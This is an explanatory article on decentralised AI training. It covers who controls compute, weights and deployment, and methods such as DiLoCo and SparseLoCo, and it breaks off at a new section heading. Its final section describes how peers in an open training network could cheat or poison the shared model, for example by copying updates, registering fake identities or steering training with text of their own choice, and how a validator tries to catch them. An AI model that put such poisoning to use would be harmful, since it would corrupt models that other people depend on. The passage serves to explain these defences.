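# Governing distributed and open AI models: why decentralised compute and decentralised model governance are different problems

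## Four kinds of control over an AI model

Decentralised AI is a loose name for attempts to spread the building or running of AI models over many parties, instead of leaving both to one company. It covers both decentralised compute, in which many independent parties supply the hardware, and decentralised model governance, in which many parties share the power to decide how to train, change, release and use a model. Either can exist without the other. Strangers on several continents can lend their machines to a training run that one small team directs, and a thousand researchers can plan a model together and train it on a single supercomputer. Much of the thinking about how to regulate advanced AI starts from the hardware, so it matters which of the two a project has decentralised.

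### Training, weights and compute

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine its output for any given input. Training is the process that sets the weights. Computer chips process a batch of text, calculate which small change to the weights would have improved the model's predictions on that batch, make the change and repeat the process with the next batch. Transformer's news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the traditional arrangement, in which all of this happens inside one huge data centre and the chips exchange updates several times a second. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code.

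Both jobs consist mostly of simple arithmetic in enormous quantities and run on accelerators, chips built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200. Compute means both the chips and the operations they perform. Operations are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the total over a training run measures the run's size. For example, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by the research institute Epoch AI, puts that run at 6 × 10²² FLOP, or six operations for each weight and each token.

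A single answer from a model takes very little compute by comparison. But popular models give many answers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference. Amazon's cloud business had estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its own workload.

### What each kind of control consists of

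The four kinds of control over a model are control over compute, training decisions, weights and deployment. One party does not necessarily have all four.

Whoever has the chips controls the compute. A developer either owns accelerators or, more commonly, rents time on a cloud provider's, and the provider can turn a customer away or, crudely, disconnect the machines. The provider can't easily see what the customer is computing. According to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short companion to the 2024 study, a data-centre operator knows little more than how many chips a customer uses, of which type, when, and with how much internet traffic. The operator may be able to tell training from inference, since a cluster that serves customers needs constant traffic while a training cluster typically reads locally stored data, but it can't tell from this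 information what the model will be able to do.

Control over training decisions covers the choice of data, the model's design, the code and the length of the training run. It also covers later adjustments such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a model behaves. A company can rent every chip it uses and still make all of these decisions itself. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original run, so anyone else with a copy of the weights can change how the model behaves after the developer has trained it.

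Control over the weights means having the complete set and being able to keep it from others. The weights are computer files, and anyone with all of them and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Those who supply hardware for training sometimes get a copy. Epoch AI notes that most decentralised training uses a method in which each participant keeps a full replica of the model on its own machines.

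Whoever controls deployment decides who can use the model, at what price, with which filters, and when access ends. A company can close an account or withdraw the model altogether if the model runs only on servers the company owns or rents, but it cannot cut off access to a copy on someone else's computer.

Any of these kinds of control can change hands separately. The developer xAI trained its Grok 3 model on Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. In 2026 a rival developer, Anthropic, made a deal to use "all of the capacity" of Colossus, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. A deal over capacity lets the customer use the chips without giving it any model that xAI trained on them.

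### Distributed and decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for two ways of training a model across multiple sites. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates a run across several physically distant pools of compute. In decentralised training, a community of contributors provides the compute and no central entity coordinates the run. Engineers used to call any training on more than one chip "distributed", but every large model now needs many chips, so that sense no longer distinguishes one large training run from another. Kryś and colleagues then classify runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many places it is located in.

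| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised (Grok 3) | Distributed (GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, with no known example | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

Distributed and decentralised training runs use much the same algorithms to synchronise distant machines, but developers choose them for different reasons. A large company spreads training across several sites because it has trouble getting enough electricity at one. The start-ups that pool other people's hardware want collectively owned, open models that can rival big companies' models.

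Not everyone uses the words this way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies "decentralized" to a hypothetical run across 23 data centres in the eastern United States. Each site would draw on 300 to 800 megawatts of spare power-plant capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre would join them. If one company coordinated the run, Kryś and colleagues would call it distributed training, and a government would have little trouble finding it. Epoch AI's later survey uses the same word both for a company's linked data centres and for thousands of small operators and individuals pooling spare machines over the internet. According to the survey, governments can track compute fairly easily in a limited number of large sites, even when those sites are far apart, but regulators could struggle to keep up with thousands of separately owned computers.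 A claim that "decentralised training" defeats regulation may therefore be true only of the pooled machines.

Researchers also disagree about how much coordination the word allows. Kryś and colleagues' definition rules out a central coordinator, yet their own example, INTELLECT-1, took contributions only from approved participants, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covenant-72B*. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that most networks of chips retain algorithmic centralisation, where a single server synchronises the copies of the model, and operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns work to the machines and monitors them. A full peer-to-peer network would have neither. Machines would join without approval, coordinate directly with one another, and verify each other's work through cryptographic proofs. No training protocol had fully achieved this as of July 2025.

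Under a strict definition, then, no run belonged in the decentralised corner of the grid. It is more practical to call a run decentralised when many independent parties supply its hardware, and to ask separately who coordinates it.

### Who supplies the hardware and who decides

The question is separate because the grid counts only the parties that contribute compute, which doesn't show how many parties have a say in the model. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, was trained on one French public supercomputer, so on the grid it would share a cell with Grok 3. But a single company made the decisions about Grok 3, while the paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants. Covenant-72B, which many independent hardware owners trained over the internet, would sit beside INTELLECT-1, although the Covenant project's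 own team chose the model's data, design and training schedule.

The table below shows who has each kind of control in five cases. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* names Microsoft's Azure supercomputers as the hardware, and Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's launch broadcast as their source for the use of several data centres. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) names Colossus as the hardware for Grok 3. Neither company published its model's weights at launch.

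| Case | Compute | Training decisions | Weights | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI, at one site | xAI | xAI, at launch | xAI |
| GPT-4.5 | Microsoft, at several sites | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Covenant-72B | Many independent peers, each with at least eight B200 chips | The project team; a validator selects which peers' work counts | Anyone, under an Apache licence | Anyone with suitable hardware |
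| BLOOM | One French public supercomputer, Jean Zay | A research collaboration with 30 working groups | Anyone, under the Responsible AI License | Anyone with suitable hardware, within the licence's terms |
| A downloaded open-weight model | The downloader, on owned or rented chips | The original developer, then anyone who trains the model further | Everyone with a copy | Each downloader |

Even for GPT-4.5, an ordinary commercial model, control is split between the company that owns the machines and the company that decides what to train on them. A government that wanted to stop such a training run could approach either company.

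Unlike the first two columns, the last two depend on whether the developer publishes the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can have them, whether the training took place in one hall or on machines scattered over the internet. BLOOM is as available for download as Covenant-72B. Decentralised training projects tend to publish their weights, but this is a choice rather than a consequence of how they train, and a company with one data centre can make the same choice.

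The hardware needed to run an open-weight model depends on how many people will use it. Kryś and colleagues mention that a single Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights. Serving many users still takes specialised chips, typically in large clusters that cost more than most people or organisations can afford. Control over compute therefore gives some control over large deployments but very little over small ones.

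### Why chips and weights pose different problems

A chip can do only so many operations per second, and while one party uses that capacity, nobody else can. Economists call such a good rival, and they call a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, as a chip's owner can. Published weights are hardly rival or excludable. Sastry and colleagues use the term "copy problem" for what happens to information after its release: copying and resharing it costs almost nothing, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

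Theft shows the contrast most clearly. A data-centre owner who discovers an intruder using its chips can throw the intruder out and regain full use of them. If a developer's weights are stolen, both the developer and the thief have a copy. Intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law give some protection, but they work badly across borders. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

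Decentralised compute and decentralised model governance therefore call for different remedies. Compute poses a practical difficulty because an authority has to find, count and reach many hardware owners. With published weights, there may be no stable number of holders to count, because the number can grow overnight without anyone buying a chip. Shared decisions pose an institutional difficulty because someone has to establish whose vote, veto or signature binds the project, which can't be determined from an inventory of hardware.

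Regulators became interested in compute because it looked like the easiest part of AI development to control. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for this view.

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, usually in large data centres with a heavy demand for power. A system of eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone adds cooling or networking.
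- It is excludable, since whoever has the chips can withhold them from particular users or uses.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. In early 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main type of accelerator.

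The study rates compute high on all four counts. It rates trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on supply-chain concentration. The last rating seems right because few organisations can build a leading model. The medium rating for excludability looks like an average of two very different situations, since a company can guard its weights fairly well before release but nobody can guard them once they are published.

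These ratings need some caution. Several of the study's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues themselves call it healthy to suspect a bias toward AI developers' interests. Satellite images may reveal a data centre but not which models it hosts, or whether it does AI work at all. Some capable models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4, so a rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

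Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that decentralised training could weaken detectability. Of the four properties, detectability suffers most when many parties supply the hardware, because a few machines in an ordinary building don't stand out. Each owner can still switch off its own chips, but excluding a user from the whole network means reaching all the owners, or whoever coordinates them. The chips are as measurable as before, though somebody has to add up the owners' figures. The supply chain barely changes. Every peer in the Covenant-72B run had to bring at least eight B200s, and those come from the same few companies. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, an October 2026 survey by the Decentralization Research Center, found that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs were still concentrated, with working alternatives everywhere else. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls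 on chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future, since the new training methods change how developers can arrange their compute without reducing how much they need.

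## How a model is trained over ordinary internet connections

The main obstacle to training a model on scattered machines is limited bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Computers in one data centre exchange data through purpose-built cables, while independent participants must use the internet. Researchers have found several ways to work around this limit. Some give every participant a complete copy of the model, while others give each participant only a piece. This difference matters for control because anyone with a complete copy can keep it.

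### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

Developers usually spread training over many chips with data parallelism. Each machine, or group of machines, has its own copy of the model and takes a share of every batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows in which direction and how strongly to change the weight. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. But a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, and the machines have to exchange one at every step.

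Epoch AI worked out in December 2025 what this would mean over consumer connections, with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). A model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years to train:

- DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
- For each update, a machine sends 671 billion numbers of 32 bits and receives as many back. That is 43 trillion bits, or about 8 days at 60 Mbps.
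- 235,000 updates of 8 days each come to roughly 5,000 years.

All of that time is spent moving data, so faster chips would not shorten it. Epoch AI also calculated that if each exchange can take at most ten minutes, the largest model that fits within that limit has about 600 million weights.

Companies that link their own data centres have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated data-parallel training of a model with 10 billion weights. The sites needed a link of about 105 gigabits per second for the chips to spend even half their time computing. That is more than 1,700 times the speed of Epoch AI's consumer connection.

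### DiLoCo

Most decentralised training is based on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted from federated averaging, an older technique for training on data that stays on separate devices. The machines still hold complete copies of the model, but they synchronise once every few hundred steps instead of at every step.

1. Every worker (a participating machine or cluster) starts with the same weights, θ, and has its own portion of the training data.
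2. Worker *r* trains its copy alone for *H* steps, known as inner steps. It uses AdamW, the standard rule for turning gradients into changes of the weights, and ends up with weights θᵣ.
3. The worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It has one number per weight, like a gradient, but it sums up *H* steps of training.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients.
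5. In the outer step, the average changes the old shared weights θ. Every worker receives the result and begins the next round from it.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and after a round one worker has moved it to 0.44 and another to 0.48. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Subtracting that from 0.50 gives 0.46, the plain average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer step also adds momentum, a fading running total of the averages from earlier rounds, so a weight moves further when successive rounds change it in the same direction. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests in which removing the momentum raised the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, from 2.76 to 2.87.

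Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on small models. A model with 150 million weights, trained by eight workers with 500 inner steps per round, reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Increasing the number of inner steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

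Each worker trains a complete copy of the model, so it must hold all the weights. A worker that stays to the end has the finished weights, and one that leaves early has an intermediate version.

#### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, which *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents as the first globally trained language model with 10 billion weights. The acknowledgements list companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI alongside individuals identified only by username. The run used up to 14 nodes (each one participant's cluster), with 112 H100 chips in total. The nodes synchronised every 100 inner steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 32.

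According to Epoch AI, the nodes computed on their own for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, though Sarfi and colleagues put the synchronisation at 8.3 minutes. On either figure, the chips spent a little over 80 percent of the time computing, which is respectable for machines on several continents.

INTELLECT-1 was weak, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to training over the internet. When Lidin and colleagues later tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it got 32.7 percent right, against 41.7 percent for Llama-2-7B, a smaller model trained in a data centre. But Llama-2-7B was trained on twice as much text, with about 1.4 times the compute. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, INTELLECT-1 scores close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. That comparison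 suggests that training over the internet caused a modest loss of capability.

### SparseLoCo

DiLoCo makes machines send updates less often, but each update is still large because a pseudo-gradient has one number for every weight. SparseLoCo, a method by Sarfi and colleagues, sends only the largest entries of the pseudo-gradient, at low precision. Two of the four authors work at Covenant AI, which used the method to train Covenant-72B.

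As in DiLoCo, each worker *r* begins a round by taking *H* inner steps and computing a pseudo-gradient Δᵣ. Each worker also keeps an error buffer, eᵣ, which has one entry per model parameter, starts at zero, and stores whatever the worker has not yet sent. Four operations follow.

1. **uᵣ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ.** The worker adds its old leftovers to the new pseudo-gradient. The factor β, 0.95 in the Covenant run, makes old leftovers fade slowly.
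2. **cᵣ = Q(Top-k(uᵣ)).** Top-k keeps the *k* entries of uᵣ that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Q is quantisation, which rounds the surviving entries to a few permitted values. Two bits allow four values. The result, cᵣ, is the message that the worker sends.
3. **eᵣ ← uᵣ − cᵣ.** Whatever the message left out, including the rounding error, goes back into the buffer. This is error feedback.
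4. **θ ← θ − α·(c₁ + … + c_R)/R.** Every worker averages the messages of all *R* workers and subtracts the average from the shared weights. The outer learning rate α sets the size of the change and was 1 for most of the Covenant run.

Error feedback keeps small but persistent changes from getting lost. If a weight's pseudo-gradient is too small to be selected in one round, it stays in the buffer and adds up over several rounds until the total is large enough.

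The buffer also replaces DiLoCo's momentum. Adding Top-k selection to DiLoCo gave poor results, probably because the momentum kept repeating the few large entries selected. SparseLoCo therefore drops the momentum and relies on the buffer, which also carries changes over from earlier rounds. Sarfi and colleagues tested the idea by giving each worker its own momentum list and removing the largest entries after every round, as error feedback does. The loss was 2.761, practically the same as DiLoCo's 2.760.

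#### Where the 146-fold compression comes from

Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's messages were more than 146 times smaller than full gradients. The figure follows from their settings for SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into chunks of 4,096 and picks the *k* largest entries in each chunk. The team set *k* to 64.

- A full chunk at 32 bits per number takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.
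- A compressed chunk contains 64 values of 2 bits each. The receiver also has to know where each value belongs, and one of 4,096 positions takes 12 bits to write down, since 2¹² = 4,096. That makes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits.
- 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146.

The reported figure matches the reduction from 32-bit gradients. Compared with 16-bit gradients, which are also common, the same messages are 73 times smaller.

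Positions take up six-sevenths of each message. A more efficient code could reduce them to about 7.4 bits per value, but Lidin and colleagues found that it slowed the system too much. Even so, compression shrinks a full 32-bit pseudo-gradient for 72 billion weights from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which a 60 Mbps connection can upload in under five minutes. Because the Covenant peers also synchronised only every 30 inner steps, each sent roughly 4,400 times less data than under ordinary data parallelism. Downloads shrink less, because each peer has to fetch the messages of all the others whose work counts.

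The compression raised the loss only slightly in small tests. On a model with 512 million weights, with eight workers and an exchange every 15 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training and 2.76 for DiLoCo. SparseLoCo sent about 3 percent of the entries in this test, twice the share that Covenant-72B later used. Rounding to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79. The choice of entries also mattered, since sending the same number at random gave a loss of 2.98.

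Each peer in a SparseLoCo run still has to hold and train a complete replica of the model, and the error buffer takes up additional memory.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

In DiLoCo the network is idle during the inner steps, then has to carry all the data at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a refinement from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them in turn. The machines continue training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later. The total amount of data stays the same, but the peak load on the connection is lower. When Sarfi and colleagues combined the idea with SparseLoCo, using three fragments, the peak fell to a third and the loss did not change.

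Streaming DiLoCo still makes all the machines keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed that requirement. Groups of chips called learners train without waiting for each other. A central program, the syncer, collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready, averages their changes and sends out the updated fragment. Each learner overwrites its own version when the update arrives. The syncer needs only a minimum number of learners to proceed, which can be as low as one, but it waits briefly for others to report if there is time to spare.

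The average gives more weight to learners that have done more work. A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps therefore gets four times the weight.

The team tested this by simulating breakdowns among 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. A version of ordinary data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips used 58 percent of its chip time for useful training, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners. The resulting 5-billion-weight models scored almost the same on text benchmarks (69.7 and 69.8). In another experiment, the team mixed two generations of Google's accelerators. The slowest learners were at least 18 percent behind the fastest, but no learner had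 to wait. Chips that are too old or too slow for a conventional cluster could therefore still be useful in this kind of run.

The failures were simulated, and the real hardware was thousands of chips, all owned by Google. The largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) had 9 billion weights. This is distributed training by one company, and the method does not check whether learners are honest. The syncer and every learner each have a full copy of the model. If an independent network adopted the design, whoever ran the syncer would be a central point of control.

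### Splitting the model between machines

A large model does not fit on a home computer's graphics card. Model parallelism avoids the problem by giving each machine only some of the weights. Over the internet, developers have most often used a form called pipeline parallelism. A language model consists of layers that process the text one after another, so one machine can hold the first few layers, the next machine the following few, and so on. Each machine passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the same chain so that every machine can adjust its own layers.

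This traffic recurs with every batch, unlike DiLoCo's occasional exchanges, but it grows more slowly than computation as models get wider. Epoch AI describes this relationship as the square-cube law, which comes from the 2023 paper on SWARM, a system for running such pipelines on unreliable machines. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of the activations that pass between machines but quadruples the arithmetic inside each machine. Machines training a larger model therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

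The start-up Pluralis has reduced the traffic further. Its method restricts the activations to a small subspace, so they can vary in only a limited number of directions and a much shorter list of numbers can describe them. Epoch AI estimates that this reduces traffic by up to 100-fold. Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and another with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers.

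A peer in a pipeline needs only its own layers, and no single peer ends up with a working model. This is the important difference from DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. Peers who together held all the layers could still assemble the model.

Pipelines can also be combined with infrequent synchronisation. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each stage of each replica, so several machines could share one replica and still exchange compressed pseudo-gradients with other groups. A network that uses SparseLoCo therefore does not have to give every participant the whole model, although Covenant-72B did.

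### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Developers now commonly follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Much of this work is inference, because the model has to write many answers to learn from. Machines that only write answers don't need to exchange gradients. They receive the current weights and send back text, which is tiny by comparison.

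Sending out new weights still takes time. With asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating answers with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, while they receive the new one. This keeps the chips in use, although the answers come from a slightly outdated model.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the network as permissionless, meaning that contributors did not need prior approval. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and training started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, partly because Prime Intellect discarded some of the answers. The method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in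 which all the answers are equally good. Discarding such groups wastes inference, which is easy to spread over the internet, but saves training, which is harder to spread.

A machine that generates answers alone has to hold all the model's weights, as it would to run any finished model. Several small machines could instead share the job as a pipeline, as they did in SYNTHETIC-2, a Prime Intellect project to generate training data.

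INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already gone through its initial training elsewhere, so it doesn't show that volunteers could build such a model from scratch. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3's success to lead to larger decentralised runs, but INTELLECT-3 may equally show that a company with access to one big cluster prefers to use it.

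### BlockTrain

A pipeline has to pass gradients backwards because the right change to an early layer depends on all the later ones. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to remove this dependence by dividing the model into blocks of layers and giving each block a task that it can learn alone. The method turns the correct next piece of text into a list of numbers and adds random noise. The block then learns to recover the correct text from the noisy numbers and the text that came before. Each block specialises in a different amount of noise. When the finished model runs, the blocks work in sequence, starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each stage.

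A worker needs only one block of the model and a small shared component. Workers with the same block average their changes from time to time. A coordinator assembles the blocks to evaluate the model, so at least one party has all the weights.

Spheroid Labs, the company behind BlockTrain, has tested it only on a very small scale. In the main test, a model of about 40 million weights that predicts text byte by byte reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training with the same set-up. That test ran as a single process on one chip. Six workers on one server reached 1.385, and a short run on three separate machines over the public internet reached 1.811. The paper also mentions 75.8 billion weights, but that figure comes from an inference speed test of an untrained model with random weights.

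One experiment casts doubt on how finely BlockTrain can divide a model. With the total fixed at 12 layers, three blocks of four layers reached a loss of 2.196 in a short run, compared with 2.728 for twelve blocks of one layer. A network of home computers would need smaller blocks, and these performed worst. Toth and Oprisa make no claim about larger models.

The table compares the methods by what a peer must hold and the size of the largest model that someone has trained with each.

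| Method | What the machines exchange | Must a peer hold the whole model? | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Full-length pseudo-gradients, every 100 steps in INTELLECT-1 | Yes | 10 billion weights (INTELLECT-1) |
| SparseLoCo | The largest entries only, every 30 steps in Covenant-72B | Yes | 72 billion (Covenant-72B) |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Fragments of the weights, through a syncer | Yes | 9 billion, on Google's machines |
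| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and gradients, for every batch | No, only some layers | 8 billion (Pluralis) |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | New weights in one direction, written answers in the other | Yes, unless several machines share it | 32 billion (INTELLECT-2), from an existing model |
| BlockTrain | One block's weights | No, only one block | About 40 million in the main test |

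So far, the largest model trained from scratch over the internet is one that every peer could copy.

### What the savings cost in quality

Copies of a model that train separately become different, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned, with the loss growing as copies are added. Epoch AI estimates from experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. It extrapolates, "naively" in its own word, that a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

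The second number follows from the first if each doubling of the number of nodes increases the compute needed by the same proportion. Going from one node to eight takes three doublings, so each adds about 14 percent, and reaching 10,000 nodes takes a little over 13. At the same rate, a run with 20 nodes would need about 1.8 times the compute.

Charles and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a fixed amount of text and divided the work among up to eight copies of each model. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights but only 1.1 percent higher for one of 2.4 billion. At 10 billion weights they tried at most four copies, and the loss was 0.3 percent higher. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing even a 1 percent gap takes a good deal more compute.

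The original DiLoCo experiments got better results with more workers, which appears to contradict this, but Douillard and colleagues gave each additional worker more text to process, so total compute grew too. Even so, the model trained with 64 workers was no better than the one trained with 16, despite using four times the compute.

The six-fold figure is highly uncertain because it extends a trend measured on up to eight copies to more than a thousand times as many. It may be too high, because the penalty shrinks in larger models, or too low, because it leaves out the effect of compression. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million weights with SparseLoCo, sending the same share of entries as Covenant-72B and synchronising every 50 steps, the loss rose from 2.89 with eight workers to 3.00 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. Their model was less than a hundredth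 of Covenant-72B's size, so the result doesn't settle whether the figure is too high or too low.

The penalty grows with the number of separate copies of the model, however many chips each copy runs on, though how fast it grows is less clear. A thousand chips in 20 large clusters therefore incur a smaller penalty than a thousand chips in a thousand homes. Unless several small machines can share a copy through a pipeline, a project that wants the most from its compute has good reason to recruit a few owners of powerful servers and turn away owners of single graphics cards.

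## How an open network checks and pays for training work

A project that trains a model on strangers' machines can't assume they all do the work. If every update earns money, a peer has a reason to upload random numbers, copy another peer's update, or register under two names and send the same update twice. Some peers may also want to damage the model. INTELLECT-1 limited these risks by accepting only approved participants. The Covenant-72B run, whose results appeared in March 2026, was open to anyone with the hardware, so the project had to judge each update without knowing who had sent it.

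The peers in that run trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They coordinated through Bittensor, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for AI-related work. Bittensor records scores and payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

### One round of the Covenant-72B run

Every peer repeated the same cycle, which Lidin and colleagues describe.

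1. The peer downloads its assigned shards (portions) of the training text. Peers fetch these ahead of time so that their chips don't have to wait.
2. For 20 minutes the peer trains its copy alone. It takes 30 inner steps, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, which makes about 11.8 million tokens.
3. It compresses its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploads the result to its own storage space at the cloud company Cloudflare, where the validator and all the other peers can read it.
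4. The validator checks and scores the uploads.
5. The validator selects at most 20 of them and announces the list.
6. Every peer downloads the selected uploads and applies their average to its copy.

With 20 peers, each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds for everything else, so the chips spent about 94.5 percent of the round computing. That is only about 1.2 percentage points less than the 95.7 percent reached in an earlier SparseLoCo run, whose model had 8 billion weights and was one-ninth the size.

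On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the shared model. The project aimed for slightly more active peers than it needed, so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. It also rejected uploads that failed a check, looked like copies or were of poor quality.

At least 70 different peer IDs contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change hands. But one owner can register several IDs, so the number of separate people or companies could be smaller than 70. No participant needed permission, but each peer was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, which meant at least 160 GPUs for a full round of 20 peers.

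### How Gauntlet scores an update

The scoring system is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. Its main measurement is the LossScore:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current set of weights, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, D is a small random sample of training text, and L is the model's loss on that text. The validator measures the loss, applies a fraction of the peer's update and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. The factor β keeps the trial step smaller than a real training step because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. Large trial steps also led to inconsistent rankings of the peers.

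A peer can get a good LossScore by copying another peer's update, since the copy lowers the loss just as well. Gauntlet therefore assigns each peer its own data in every round, and the validator calculates the LossScore twice, on the assigned data and on other data. Training on a text usually improves a model's predictions of that text more than of other text, so an honest peer's update should score better on its assigned data. A copied update comes from training on another peer's data and has no such advantage. One comparison is weak evidence, so the validator keeps a running average, μ, counting +1 when the update scores better on the assigned data and −1 when it doesn't. μ rises above zero for an honest peer and stays close to zero for a copier.

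LossScores also vary from round to round, even for a peer that changes nothing, and the validator has time to test only a few peers per round (five in the 1.2-billion-weight run). The order of the peers within a round is more reliable. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers it has tested in each round and updates a long-term rating for each with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. In simulations, a peer that trained on twice as much text soon had a higher rating than a normal peer, and one that had fallen three rounds behind dropped below the normal peer.

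Many more peers go through quick checks. The validator checks that the upload arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the two copies have diverged. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

A peer's score is μ times its rating. In the 2025 design, payment is proportional to the square of the difference between a peer's score and the lowest score. If ten small peers each score a tenth as far above the lowest score as one large peer, together they earn only a tenth as much. Lidin and colleagues chose the square to encourage owners to combine their chips into one strong peer instead of registering many weak ones. This rule makes fake identities less profitable, but it also disadvantages people with a single graphics card.

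An update can damage the model just by being very large, and one might get through before the peer's rating falls. The Covenant run therefore scaled updates relative to their median norm, where the norm is an update's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). One huge update hardly moves the median, though it would distort an average. Scaling limits how far a single peer can push the model, but not in which direction. The 2025 paper acknowledges that malicious behaviour can escape the scoring. For example, a peer can also train on text of its own choice, as long as it uses its assigned data and the loss on the validator's samples falls.

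### How good the model is

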